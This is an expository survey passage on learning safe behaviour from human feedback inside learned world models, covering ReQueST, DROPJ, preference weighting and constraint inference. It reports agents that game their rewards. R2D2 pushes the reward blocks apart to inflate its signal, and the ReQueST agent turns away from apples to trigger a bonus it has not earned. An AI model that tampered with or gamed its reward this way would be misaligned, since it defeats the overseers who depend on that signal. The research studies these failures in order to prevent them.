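Under the sketches, an agent next to an apple earns a high reward at every step until it eats the apple, so its best plan would be to walk up to an apple and stay there. The reward model could not detect that an apple had been eaten, because its input was a single frame. The researchers therefore added a rule by hand. It gives a bonus of 100 when the predicted reward reaches at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when a nearby apple suddenly vanishes.

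The finished agent plans by MPC. In each of its 128 imagined rollouts, it turns in one direction for a random time and then goes straight. A 15-second episode took about 15 minutes to run on 50 machines, which would be far too slow for most robots.

### Fewer falls and fewer apples

The standard agent that fell more than 900 times used an algorithm called R2D2 and learned from the arena's true rewards. In the same cliff-edge arenas, the ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the R2D2 agent ate three. Training the ReQueST agent involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the arena, and contractors caused all of them while recording trajectories. An agent that moved at random ate about one apple and fell in roughly half of its test episodes, so the task wasn't trivial.

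Even a large reduction leaves many accidents. Cutting 900 falls to a twentieth leaves 45, and cutting them to a third leaves 300. Contractors rarely fall, but they have to record thousands of trajectories. At one fall per 100 trajectories, they would fall 150 times over 15,000. Rahtz and colleagues say they did not try very hard to prevent these falls, and that paying people to be careful could bring the number close to zero.

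They also suggest recording people at tasks they already do, which would add no new accidents. However, such recordings may contain little exploration. A person loading a dishwasher at home has no reason to try odd movements or approach hazards from several directions, as the contractors were told to do.

The agent needed the sketched curves to perform well. When the researchers used the three labels of the original ReQueST instead, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had few examples of success. A sketch provides information in every frame that shows an apple. Sparse labels had worked in Car Racing, where a car on the road constantly reaches new patches.

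The researchers also measured how much data each model needs. For the world model, they generated up to 100,000 trajectories of random movement and trained on 20 different amounts, one of which gave an unusable model. Prediction error fell smoothly as the data grew, with no threshold below which the method suddenly stopped working. The decline roughly followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by a similar proportion. For the reward model, the number of apples the agent ate stopped rising after about 250 sketches, so the contractor's later hours of sketching added little.

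### Why the ordinary learner pushed the blocks apart

R2D2 hardly did the task in the dangerous-blocks arenas. Instead, it went to the blocks and pushed them as far apart as it could, because of how the reward depended on the blocks.

One of them, the base block, starts at position $b_0$ and is supposed to stay there. To send a reward of r, the arena places the other one, the offset block, at $b_0 + 1 + r$, in metres. The agent receives the distance between the blocks minus 1, which equals r if nobody has touched them. If the agent pushes the offset block, the arena puts it back on the next step, so the error is brief. But the arena does not put back the base block. If the agent pushes it a distance D away from the other block, the reward becomes

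$$(b_0 + 1 + r) - (b_0 - D) - 1 = r + D$$

at every step until the episode ends. A push of two metres with 800 steps left brings in 1,600, while the three apples together are worth 3.

Pushing the blocks is therefore the best policy under the signal R2D2 receives. Rahtz and colleagues add that the inflated signal drowned out the reward for apples. Kumar and colleagues describe the same behaviour in another reinforcement learning agent, which went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples.

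The ReQueST agent was the only one that could do the task. Its rewards came from a network trained on sketches before the agent acted, so moving the blocks could not change them. The contractors had also sketched a reward of −10 for going near a block. R2D2 had neither protection. Moving the blocks could change its rewards, which included no penalty for touching a block in these arenas, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two protections. The comparison is good evidence that an exposed reward signal encourages tampering, but weaker evidence about how well ReQueST teaches an agent to avoid a hazard. The ReQueST agent touched the blocks more often than it fell off the edge in the other version, mainly because the blocks were hard to avoid in the smaller arenas.

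Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent has little or no opportunity to tamper when it learns from previously collected data. They expect this protection to weaken in practice, because developers will tend to alternate between running an agent, collecting feedback and retraining it. The agent's actions can then affect the feedback for the next round.

### Avoiding a fall that no recording contains

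The world model's training data included some accidental falls by the contractors, which might have been the only reason the agent avoided the edge. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by deleting every trajectory that contained a violation. They retrained the world model on the rest, had contractors sketch rewards for new clips it generated, and trained new reward models on those sketches. The resulting agents were about as safe as before in both versions of the arena.

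The instructions for sketching probably explain this. Contractors drew a reward of −10 as soon as the agent came too close to the edge. The people who made the recordings had often walked near the edge without falling, so the world model had plenty of examples of the approach. When the planner simulates walking towards the edge, the model needs to predict correctly only up to the point where the penalty starts, because a plan that reaches that point has already lost reward.

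The method therefore depends on *near-unsafe states*, which are harmless but recognisable to people as close to danger. Rahtz and colleagues did not test recordings that lacked these states. A data collector who stayed in the middle of the arena would be safer still, but the world model would then have to predict what the area near the edge looks like without data from it.

As in the original ReQueST, enough reward can outweigh the penalty. After rescaling, the penalty for being near the edge is about 1 per step and the bonus for eating an apple is 100, so a planner would gain reward overall by spending 20 steps there to reach an apple.

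### When danger comes without warning

Some dangers have almost no intermediate states between safety and disaster. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe while the gripper is closed, but almost as soon as the gripper opens, it is too late to save the cup. A careful person can therefore record hardly any states that a contractor could mark as too close to danger.

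They propose two possible solutions. Developers could record a robot dropping plastic cups and hope that the world model's predictions carry over to porcelain. Or the agent might stay so close to well-rewarded behaviour, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed, that it never needs to predict what happens if the cup falls. The second solution would fail in the dangerous-blocks arenas, where the hazard is on the way to the goal.

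*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a video world model to a cup-moving task on a real robot arm, using only successful demonstrations. The study then gave the model 71 action sequences that had failed on the robot. For 65 of them, the predicted images were closer to a successful outcome than to the actual failure. In one example, the real gripper released the cup while the model showed it still holding on. This automatic comparison probably overstates how often this happens. On a separate set of 15 failed sequences, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human judges classed 8 that way. But even 8 out of 15 would be far too many for a planner that relies on the model to rule out actions that would drop the cup.

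Xu and colleagues corrected much of this by altering the actions in successful demonstrations, running the altered versions on the robot, and training the model on the results. On held-out failures, a model given further training on successes alone made success-like predictions in 27 of 30 cases, compared with 10 of 30 for the model trained on the altered runs. The method required 90 recorded failures on the real robot, which is acceptable with a sturdy cup but would be expensive with porcelain. They also could not establish that failures with the cup improved predictions for picking up a cube. A cube differs more from a cup than porcelain does from plastic, but the result offers little support for learning about accidents with expensive objects from accidents with cheap ones.

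The success with safe-only data therefore applies to hazards like a cliff edge, where a careful person passes close by and others can see the danger approaching. It also depends on having many people who can collect the data. Only a few experts can fly a helicopter safely through aerobatics, and Rahtz and colleagues expect a world model would need recordings of the manoeuvres themselves, because the helicopter behaves differently during them.

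The people who judge the clips must also be able to recognise danger. A contractor can easily spot a cliff edge or a red block, but future AI systems might find ways to tamper that look harmless to a human observer. More sketches would not help if observers kept drawing high curves for that behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues say that solving this problem would require progress on *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that help people supervise behaviour they can't evaluate unaided.

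### What went wrong in the imagined arena

The agent missed about one apple in three. To find out why, Rahtz and colleagues started the world model from a frame where the real agent had failed and used the keyboard to move around inside it while a graph showed the predicted reward. They also looked at the imagined rollouts the planner had rejected. In one episode, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. One of the rejected rollouts led to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it.

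Such outright blindness was rare. More often, the generated images were flawed. Apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved, and the predicted reward fluctuated with them. In long rollouts, the scene sometimes degraded into a jumble of colours. These faults also made the contractors' work harder, because they had to judge distances to blurred apples. Some faults remained even in the model trained on 100,000 trajectories, so the researchers suspected that the network's design was the main limitation.

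The agent also exploited the hand-written bonus. It walked up to an apple until the predicted reward passed 0.7, then turned sharply away. With the apple out of view, the predicted reward dropped below 0.1, which triggered the bonus of 100 although the agent had eaten nothing. It could then turn back and repeat this.

ReQueST's high-reward queries are meant to catch this sort of reward hacking before deployment. They missed this hack because the search optimised for clips that the reward model scored highly, and the bonus was a separate rule applied afterwards. Such a search can expose flaws only in the part of the reward that it optimises. The researchers concluded that they should have considered from the start whether a network given single frames could recognise the event they cared about.

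### Judging safety before deployment

With a good enough world model, developers could also test the finished agent in imagined episodes, count the accidents, and deploy it only if there were few enough. Rahtz and colleagues hoped to do this but could not, because their models did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. The safety results for the finished agents come from running them in the Unity arena.

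The researchers also had trouble choosing between reward models. The usual method is to hold back some of the sketches and measure how well each model predicts them. This score was a poor predictor of how well the agent would perform, partly because the sketched clips did not cover the same situations that the agent met later. Building a better test set by hand for all six arenas would have taken too long. Instead, they chose the reward model's training settings by seeing which agents did best in the "real" arena, and they acknowledge that nobody could do this in a real-world application.

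This weakens the headline result, because the falls reported for ReQueST's training are all contractors' mistakes and leave out any falls by agents during these trial runs. With a physical robot, those would be real accidents before deployment. R2D2's total likewise covers only its final training runs, not the earlier ones used to tune it, so the comparison between the two may still be fair. But the experiment does not show that developers could have produced the same ReQueST agent without running worse versions of it near the edge.

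World models have improved a great deal since 2022, and researchers now routinely test robot policies inside them, but accidents remain difficult to predict accurately. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares imagined runs of robot policies with reference runs, and finds that models whose predicted outcomes tracked the real ones well could still be wrong about which failures occurred or when. A developer who wants to know whether a robot will drop a cup or hit a person needs accurate predictions of specific failures as well as the overall success rate.

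Rahtz and colleagues found that the most informative way to check the world model was to explore it themselves. They could try things that the recordings might lack, such as walking off the edge backwards, and see at once whether the picture and the predicted reward made sense. Exploring each model takes a person's time, so they could not compare large numbers of models this way. The human-driven clips that Kazantzidis and colleagues compared with ReQueST's queries came from this kind of exploration. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a later version in which people explore the model through a virtual-reality headset, note where it goes wrong, and collect more real data there.

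## DROPJ: a person explores inside the world model

Kazantzidis and colleagues used this kind of hand exploration to produce the clips that people judge, in a method called DROPJ, short for "Dream-World Reward Learning from One-Shot Human Preferences and Justifications". The "dream world" is the world model. "One-shot" means a person explores it once, at the start, whereas ReQueST's user has to wait after each round of labels while a computer composes new clips. The feedback is also different, because the person compares two clips and says whether each is safe instead of labelling every frame.

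### From labelling frames to comparing clips

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (Liu, Datta and colleagues, 2023) had already replaced ReQueST's frame-by-frame labels with comparisons, because labelling every state is a lot of work. In its method, MoP-RL, a person chooses which of two imagined trajectories they prefer. The trajectories come from the planner, so they take almost no extra work to produce. The planner simulates a batch of action sequences, keeps the best few, draws a new batch similar to those, and repeats. MoP-RL saves some trajectories from every round, so the collection includes both poor early guesses and better later ones. It then selects the pairs whose comparison should reveal most about the reward.

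In a simulated maze, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE, which learns from preferences without a world model, needed 200. But MoP-RL first collected 1,000 trajectories of random movement to train its world model, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's warm-up. In total, MoP-RL used about three times as much real interaction, which is worthwhile only if later tasks reuse the world model. It also acts in the real environment while its reward model is only partly trained. A program that never made mistakes answered all the preference questions, and Liu and colleagues left safety-critical tasks to future work.

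The safety questions in DROPJ come from *How to Train Your Agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022). In that study, an agent on a small grid with deadly water squares proposed two moves. A person chose between them and could add a warning that at least one was deadly. In simulation, an earlier method that used preferences alone averaged 0.07 deaths during training. Adding the warnings reduced this to 0.04, and asking about further moves after each warning reduced it to 0.02. Standard trial-and-error learning caused at least 20 deaths. Eight participants also trained a small wheeled robot this way, in about five minutes each. Someone had to be present to answer before the agent moved, but DROPJ applies the warnings to imagined clips, which a person can judge at any time.

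### Driving, judging and planning

The experiments use Car Racing again. The first step was to fit a world model to 600 hand-driven episodes of 1,000 steps each. Fitting it took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

A person then drives inside the world model with the arrow keys. The program shows the predicted state as a picture, the person presses a key, and the model predicts the next state. The person tries different manoeuvres and leaves the road on purpose, which does no harm in the model. Ten episodes of about 30 seconds each provided enough clips.

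Robotics researchers use the same technique to produce demonstrations. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), an operator controls a robot inside a learned simulator, and a policy learns by imitating the recordings. *HapticWorld* (2026) also predicts the forces on the robot's joints and passes them to the operator. Those recordings have to show the task done well, but DROPJ can also use bad driving because its agent never copies the driver.

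In the third step, the program shows the person randomly chosen pairs of 20-step clips, and the person labels each clip safe or unsafe. If only one is safe, it wins automatically, and if neither is, the pair counts as a tie. If both are safe, the person picks the better one or calls it a tie. A clip is better if, for example, the car covers more distance or takes a difficult turn. The person can skip pairs that are too garbled to judge. Each pair took 7.9 seconds on average, half a second more than without the safety labels, so 500 pairs took about 66 minutes.

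These answers train a reward model. The agent then drives in the real game using MPC, comparing 15 sequences of 15 steps and replanning every four steps. *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier conference version of the study, gives an example in which turning hard left for all 15 steps had a predicted return of −1.43 and driving straight had 0.63. Steering right for one step and then driving straight had the highest predicted return, 0.80, so the agent began that sequence.

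### How the answers become rewards

The reward model gives every step a number, but the person only compares whole clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical formula for paired comparisons, connects the two. Write R(A) for the total predicted reward over clip A. The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

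Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 3 for clip A gives about 95%. DROPJ turns each answer into a label μ between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the reward model to minimise

$$-\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1-\mu) \log P(B \succ A)$$

summed over all the pairs. For a single pair, this is smallest when the predicted probability equals μ, which happens when

$$R(A) - R(B) = \ln \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}.$$

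Each label therefore asks for a particular difference in reward:

| Answer | Label μ | Difference R(A) − R(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is safe | 1 | As large as possible |
| Both are safe and A is better | 0.75 | ln 3, about 1.1 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are safe and B is better | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Only B is safe | 0 | As far below zero as possible |

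With a label of 0.75, training widens A's lead when it is below 1.1 and narrows it when it is above. With a label of 1, the lead keeps growing because the predicted probability can approach 1 but never reach it. The increases get smaller and continue until training ends or other labels offset them.

The designer chooses two weights, $w_s$ for preferences based on safety (here 1) and $w_{def}$ for those based on any other reason (here 0.75). Ordinary preference learning uses a label of 1 for both, so a car that gets slightly further along the road is preferred as strongly as a car that stays on the road while the other leaves it. DROPJ keeps the safety labels at 1 and weakens the labels about speed and distance, so that they compete less with safety.

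The labels don't record how bad a violation is. A clip of a car with one wheel on the kerb is rated the same as a clip of a car deep in a field, since both are unsafe.

### Less grass, lower return

For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent on the game's own rewards. It reached a return of about 2,800, the highest in the study, but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

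An agent trained on plain preferences, with ties allowed but no safety questions, had an average return of 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps on the grass. Adding the safety questions cut the average return by 13%, to 2,097, and the share of steps on the grass to 0.0%. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.0058 for return and p = 0.0215 for grass). Compared with an agent trained on plain preferences without ties, the evidence for less time on the grass was stronger (p = 0.0036), but the lower return could have been due to chance (p = 0.16).

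The agent trained with safety questions slowed down for bends, while the others often kept going and briefly ran onto the grass or spun out. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest using plain preferences for a real car race and safety questions for driving in a city centre.

Each agent drove only ten test episodes, which is too few to establish a low accident rate. An agent that touches the grass in 20% of episodes would still have about an 11% chance of avoiding it in all ten.

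The gain in safety came from the safety questions rather than the switch to comparisons. Given the same kind of human-driven clips and the same labelling time, agents trained on preferences earned much more than agents trained on ReQueST's three labels once labelling exceeded 20 minutes. But preferences alone had no clear effect on how much the agent drove on the grass.

DROPJ needed much less computer time than ReQueST. ReQueST took about 242 minutes to compose the 75 clips for its best agent, while the human driver took five minutes to produce enough clips for DROPJ. ReQueST reached a similar return with 45 clips, but those still took 145 minutes. Its search also gets harder as the number of possible actions grows. A human driver avoids this problem, provided there is a practical way to control the car or robot by hand.

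### Does a heavier label make the agent safe?

Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem stating that a reward model trained with safety justifications puts safe behaviour ahead of other objectives. It assumes that $w_s > w_{def} > 0.5$. The proof looks at how strongly each label pulls on the difference R(A) − R(B) during training. The strength of this pull is

$$|P(A \succ B) - \mu|.$$

When the model gives both outcomes equal probability, P is 0.5, so the safety label of 1 pulls with strength 0.5, twice the 0.25 of a label of 0.75.

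This shows only that safety labels carry more weight while the model is undecided, a much weaker result than the theorem's conclusion. Once the model has learned to give a safe clip a P of 0.9, the clip's safety label pulls with strength 0.1, less than a speed label on a pair the model is still undecided about. The proof also does not cover clips that nobody judged, mistakes in the world model, or cases where none of the planner's 15 sequences is safe. As in ReQueST, enough progress along the road can still outweigh a step on the grass.

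The conference version tested 16 combinations of weights. The first row below is equivalent to plain preferences. The other six rows are all the combinations that satisfy the theorem's condition.

| $w_{def}$ | $w_s$ | Lead requested for a safe clip over an unsafe one | Return | Steps on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No limit | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 1,082 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1,272 | 13.1% |
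| 0.75 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1,332 | 11.7% |
| 0.6 | 1 | No limit | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 1 | No limit | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | No limit | 2,034 | 1.1% |

Three of the six agents spent more time on the grass than the agent trained on plain preferences, so the theorem's condition is not enough to make an agent safer. All three had $w_s$ below 1, and the formula for the reward difference suggests why this matters. With weights of 0.75 for driving better and 0.9 for staying safe, staying safe adds 2.2 to the reward difference, exactly twice the 1.1 for driving better, so two improvements in driving could make up for leaving the road. With $w_s = 1$ the labels do not set how many improvements would be enough, although the finished reward model always does.

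Another option is to keep safety out of the reward. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) also combines preferences with a safe or unsafe label for each clip, but trains the policy directly, without a reward model or a world model. Its method, PreSa, fits the preferences subject to a constraint on the safety labels. The policy must make safe clips more likely and unsafe ones less likely, well enough to classify clips correctly with an average probability of at least δ. A multiplier enforces this constraint, just as λ enforces a cost budget.

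In simulated control tasks, PreSa was at least as safe as methods that had access to the true costs. But its constraint applies to the average classification of recorded clips and does not directly limit how often the trained agent has an accident. Its recordings must also include unsafe behaviour, whereas DROPJ can get unsafe clips from a person driving in the world model.

### Several dangers at once

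Kazantzidis and colleagues also built a harder version of the game, with potholes that slow the car down and other cars it can hit. The designer ranks the reasons for rejecting a clip, for example collisions first, then potholes, then grass, then everything else. The person compares clips A and B, names the most serious problem in either, and chooses the better clip. Of the problems in the clips, only the one named affects the label, so a car that hits another car while on the grass counts only as a collision. If the named problem has weight w, the label is w when the person prefers A, 1 − w when they prefer B, and 0.5 for a tie.

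The full version needed 800 recorded episodes, 60 episodes of driving inside the world model and 1,500 comparisons. At an average of nine seconds each, the comparisons took almost four hours.

With potholes but no other cars, lowering the weight for ordinary reasons to 0.75 improved both safety and return. The agent trained with all weights at 1 got stuck in potholes more often and lost time there. When other cars were present, the same change reduced collisions but increased contact with grass and potholes. Some preferences labeled as having ordinary reasons had also encouraged safe driving, because people preferred clips in which the car kept its distance from obstacles, even when neither clip contained an accident. Lowering the weight reduced the influence of those preferences.

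Small changes in the weights visibly changed how the agent drove. When the weights for potholes and cars were lowered from 1 to 0.98, the agent almost stopped driving on the grass but hit more potholes and cars. When only the grass weight was lowered to 0.98, the agent hit very few potholes and had no collisions but drove on the grass more. This is less surprising given the formula, in which a weight of 0.98 sets a target lead of about 3.9 and a weight of 1 sets no limit.

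Lowering the priority of one danger can also make another more likely. When the researchers lowered only the weight for collisions, the agent hit more potholes as well, because collisions often pushed it into them.

### Poor world models, altered roads and wrong answers

To test how much DROPJ depends on its world model, Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained the model on 25 and then 10 of the 600 recordings, repeating the human driving and the comparisons each time. With 25 recordings, the model could barely reproduce turns, yet the agent still drove fairly well, and the version with safety questions lost little return or safety. One likely reason is that the agent plans only 15 steps ahead and replans every four, so errors have little time to build up. With 10 recordings, planning failed and the car managed only trivial driving. The version with obstacles generally needed more data.

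The researchers also changed the game after training. Reversing the direction of travel or widening the road did little harm. On a narrower road, the agent trained on plain preferences could not stay on the tarmac unless the researchers retuned its planner. The agent trained with safety questions tried to stay on even when it barely fitted, and sometimes stopped at very sharp bends. Changing the colour of either the road or the grass had little effect, but changing both greatly reduced performance. The reward model had probably learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger, so changing both colours removed the cues it relied on.

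The damage from wrong answers varied greatly with the question. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the agents trained on plain preferences got much worse, while DROPJ's agents lost some return but still kept almost entirely off the grass. In DROPJ, a wrong answer on such a pair trains the model toward a difference of at most 1.1 in the wrong direction, but with plain preferences that difference has no limit.

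DROPJ doesn't limit mistakes about safety either. When the researchers corrupted answers for pairs with at least one unsafe clip, DROPJ stayed partly safe with up to 10% of those answers wrong, but it collapsed beyond 15%.

A second person judged the same 600 pairs, and both people skipped 172 of them, often because the pictures were garbled. Among the pairs both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of those with two safe clips. Both rates are well within what DROPJ tolerated. An agent trained on the second person's answers had a similar return and never touched the grass, though it drove slightly closer to the edge. However, both labellers understood the task well and grass is easy to recognise, so disagreement about safety could be far more common where the danger is harder to see.

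### The violations behind "zero unsafe states"

Kazantzidis and colleagues report that DROPJ has no unsafe states during training, because all the learning takes place inside the world model. Their claim leaves out the recordings used to build that model. The drivers in those recordings explored mostly safely but sometimes left the road on purpose, to represent past failures or controlled tests, and those departures count as training-time violations.

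The study does not report how many steps the drivers spent on the grass. The recordings contain 600,000 steps, so the drivers would have matched the ordinary agent's 50,000 if they had spent about one step in twelve there. Their total is probably lower, since most of the driving was safe, but it is not zero.

For real tasks, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest collecting such recordings without causing harm, for example by having a vehicle stop gently against foam barriers. For a task near a cliff, they would count being close to the edge as unsafe, as in the sketches for the apple arena. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot.

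Choosing the weights can also cause violations. The 16 agents in the weight test spent a total of about 48,000 steps on the grass, if each drove ten episodes of 1,000 steps like the study's other agents. That is nearly as many as the ordinary agent spent there in training. A developer could avoid these violations in Car Racing by keeping the recommended weights. But a new task with several dangers might need its own weights, and an agent with badly chosen ones would have accidents in the real environment.

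It is unclear whether DROPJ would work in Car Racing if the world model learned only from recordings of safe driving, because Kazantzidis and colleagues did not repeat Rahtz and colleagues' test of deleting every recording that contained a violation. When the person tried to drive off the road, a world model trained only on safe driving might keep the car on the road or produce a garbled picture, which the person would have to skip.

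## Inferring what is forbidden from what demonstrators avoid

ReQueST and DROPJ both depend on people labelling imagined behaviour as unsafe. Recordings of safe behaviour may contain some of the same information. If every lorry driver in a town takes the same detour around a bridge, a rule such as a weight limit probably forbids the direct route. *Constraint inference* is the task of inferring such rules from what demonstrators avoid.

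Researchers also call this *inverse constrained reinforcement learning*. It infers costs from demonstrated behaviour, whereas ordinary constrained reinforcement learning starts with known costs and looks for a policy that respects them. The inverse approach is most useful for rules that people follow but would struggle to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a driver merging onto a motorway, who can leave less space in slow, heavy traffic but needs more at high speed in bad weather.

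### Why a detour suggests a prohibition

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents a method for calculating what is forbidden from what demonstrators avoid. The method starts with a "nominal" model of the environment, which includes the states, the actions, the result of each action and the reward, but not the prohibitions. A nominal model of driving might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h. If nobody recorded on a particular road exceeds 100 km/h, the method can infer a speed limit there.

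The calculation assumes that demonstrators usually choose well, but not always. If actions have predictable results, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where R(τ) is its total reward. A constraint C rules out some trajectories, and the probabilities of the rest must still add up to 1, so each is divided by

$$Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\tau)}.$$

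The likelihood of N independent demonstrations is then

$$P(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N \mid C) = \frac{\prod_i e^{R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)^N}$$

if C allows all of them, and zero if it excludes even one. The numerator does not depend on C. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C), which removes as many probable alternatives as possible without excluding any demonstration.

Suppose only two paths lead to a goal, a short one with a reward of −2 and a long one with a reward of −4, and ten demonstrators all take the long one.

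| | Nothing forbidden | Short path forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Z(C) | e⁻² + e⁻⁴ = 0.154 | e⁻⁴ = 0.018 |
| Probability of the long path | 0.119 | 1 |
| Likelihood of ten long-path demonstrations | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

One demonstration favours the prohibition by about 8 to 1, and ten favour it by more than a billion to one. But if an eleventh demonstrator takes the short path, the likelihood under the prohibition drops to zero. The method therefore needs recordings without any violations.

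Maximising likelihood alone would also forbid far too much. Z(C) is smallest when every state and action missing from the recordings is banned, which would leave the agent able only to copy. Scobee and Sastry instead add one prohibition at a time, each time choosing the state, action or feature whose removal eliminates the most remaining probability. They stop when another prohibition would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded behaviour.

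In a test of the method, 16 volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. The method divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the obstacle's squares, but the ones it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three empty squares. A lower stopping threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false alarms.

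The nominal model is a large requirement, because a model that gives the result of every action is already most of a simulator. The method infers what is forbidden, but it does not learn how the environment responds to actions.

### Danger, habit or lack of profit

People avoid things for many reasons besides danger, and the calculation can distinguish these reasons from danger only if the reward includes them. The figure of −4 assumes that the long path has no advantages. Suppose the demonstrators enjoy the view along it enough to add 4 points, making its true reward 0. With nothing forbidden, the probability of the long path is then 0.88, and ten demonstrations of it have a likelihood of 0.28. No prohibition is needed to explain the detour, but a method that still uses −4 would infer one with great confidence. Habit can cause the same error, since a driver who has never tried the short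 road produces the same recordings as one who knows that it is dangerous.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally assume that the reward is known. Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward by recording people in the same room without the obstacle, but this is impossible when the hazard can't be removed, as with a cliff.

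The method tends to miss dangers that nobody has a reason to approach. Missed prohibitions reduce safety, whereas false ones mainly reduce performance. Suppose the example has a third path, with a reward of −8, and the method has already banned the short one. Ten demonstrations of the long path then have a likelihood of 0.83 if the third path is open and 1 if it is forbidden, so they provide almost no evidence about whether it is safe. In a test on a 9 × 9 grid with the goal to the right of the start, the method also failed to detect a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the goal would hardly ever make that move anyway.

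Such a gap does no harm until the task changes. If the goal moves and the third path becomes the quickest, the agent has no reason to avoid it. The trap behind the goal in ReQueST's navigation task is a similar danger. The usual way to resolve ambiguity is to choose the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour, and this set omits these dangers because the behaviour can be explained without them.

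When the method does find a constraint, it carries over to new tasks better than a learned penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues compare the two in an example where a shortcut is worth 10 and a detour is worth 9. If experts always take the detour, a learner could explain this with a penalty of 1.5 on the shortcut, reducing its value to 8.5. In a new environment where the detour is worth only 8, the agent would take the shortcut because 8.5 is still higher. A learner that had inferred a prohibition would still take the detour.

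### Finding the rule by breaking it

Most real tasks have too many states and actions to test prohibitions one by one. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation by replacing their list of forbidden states and actions with a neural network, which estimates the probability that a given action is allowed in a given state.

Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints. It then compares where this policy goes with where the demonstrators went, and trains the network to rate places that only the policy visits as less acceptable, so the policy has to find another route. The loop ends when the policy behaves like the demonstrators. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a similar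 loop, with a known reward, to learn the kind of function engineers use in safety filters.

The first policy in this loop has no constraints yet, so it takes the short path. If that path leads over a cliff, the algorithm learns about the cliff when the agent goes over it. Outside a simulator, each round could therefore add violations during training, even though all the demonstrations were safe. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) likewise objects that current methods often assume continuous exploration, which can be costly or unsafe.

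### Certifying only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes a more cautious approach. Its method, CoCoRL, assumes only that every demonstrated policy was safe, meaning that its expected costs stayed within fixed but unknown budgets. The demonstrators' rewards can remain unknown because the method does not depend on explaining why they avoided anything.

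CoCoRL describes each policy by the expected totals of certain features, written f(π), and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies stay within a budget, so does any mixture of them. CoCoRL therefore accepts a policy π if its features are a weighted average of those of the k demonstrated policies:

$$f(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i f(\pi_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i = 1.$$

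Suppose the features are average speed and average distance from the car in front. One driver averages 30 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, and another averages 60 km/h with a gap of 30 metres. CoCoRL accepts 45 km/h with a gap of 20 metres, which is halfway between them. It rejects 60 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, since the slower driver's short gap may be safe only at low speed. It also rejects 30 km/h with a gap of 30 metres, which looks safer than either demonstration, because nothing in the data shows that a longer gap is safer.

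Lindner and colleagues proved that every policy CoCoRL accepts is safe under these assumptions. They also proved that no method could safely accept more policies without further assumptions, because any policy CoCoRL rejects would violate some possible constraints that fit all the demonstrations.

The guarantee depends on the choice of features. If some demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and others on the right, and the only feature is average sideways position, CoCoRL would accept a robot that drives straight into the pillar. Its average position is the same as that of an even mixture of the two groups. Collisions are not a weighted sum of positions, so they need their own feature. In Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment, the features included indicators for crashing and leaving the road. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, not individual episodes.

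The driving experiment used a simulated four-way intersection. CoCoRL learned from cars turning left or right and then had to drive straight, which no demonstration showed. It drove safely and, with about 200 demonstrations, also earned high returns. Agents that inferred rewards instead of constraints usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars. When CoCoRL found no acceptable policy, it fell back on a controller that stopped before the intersection and earned no reward.

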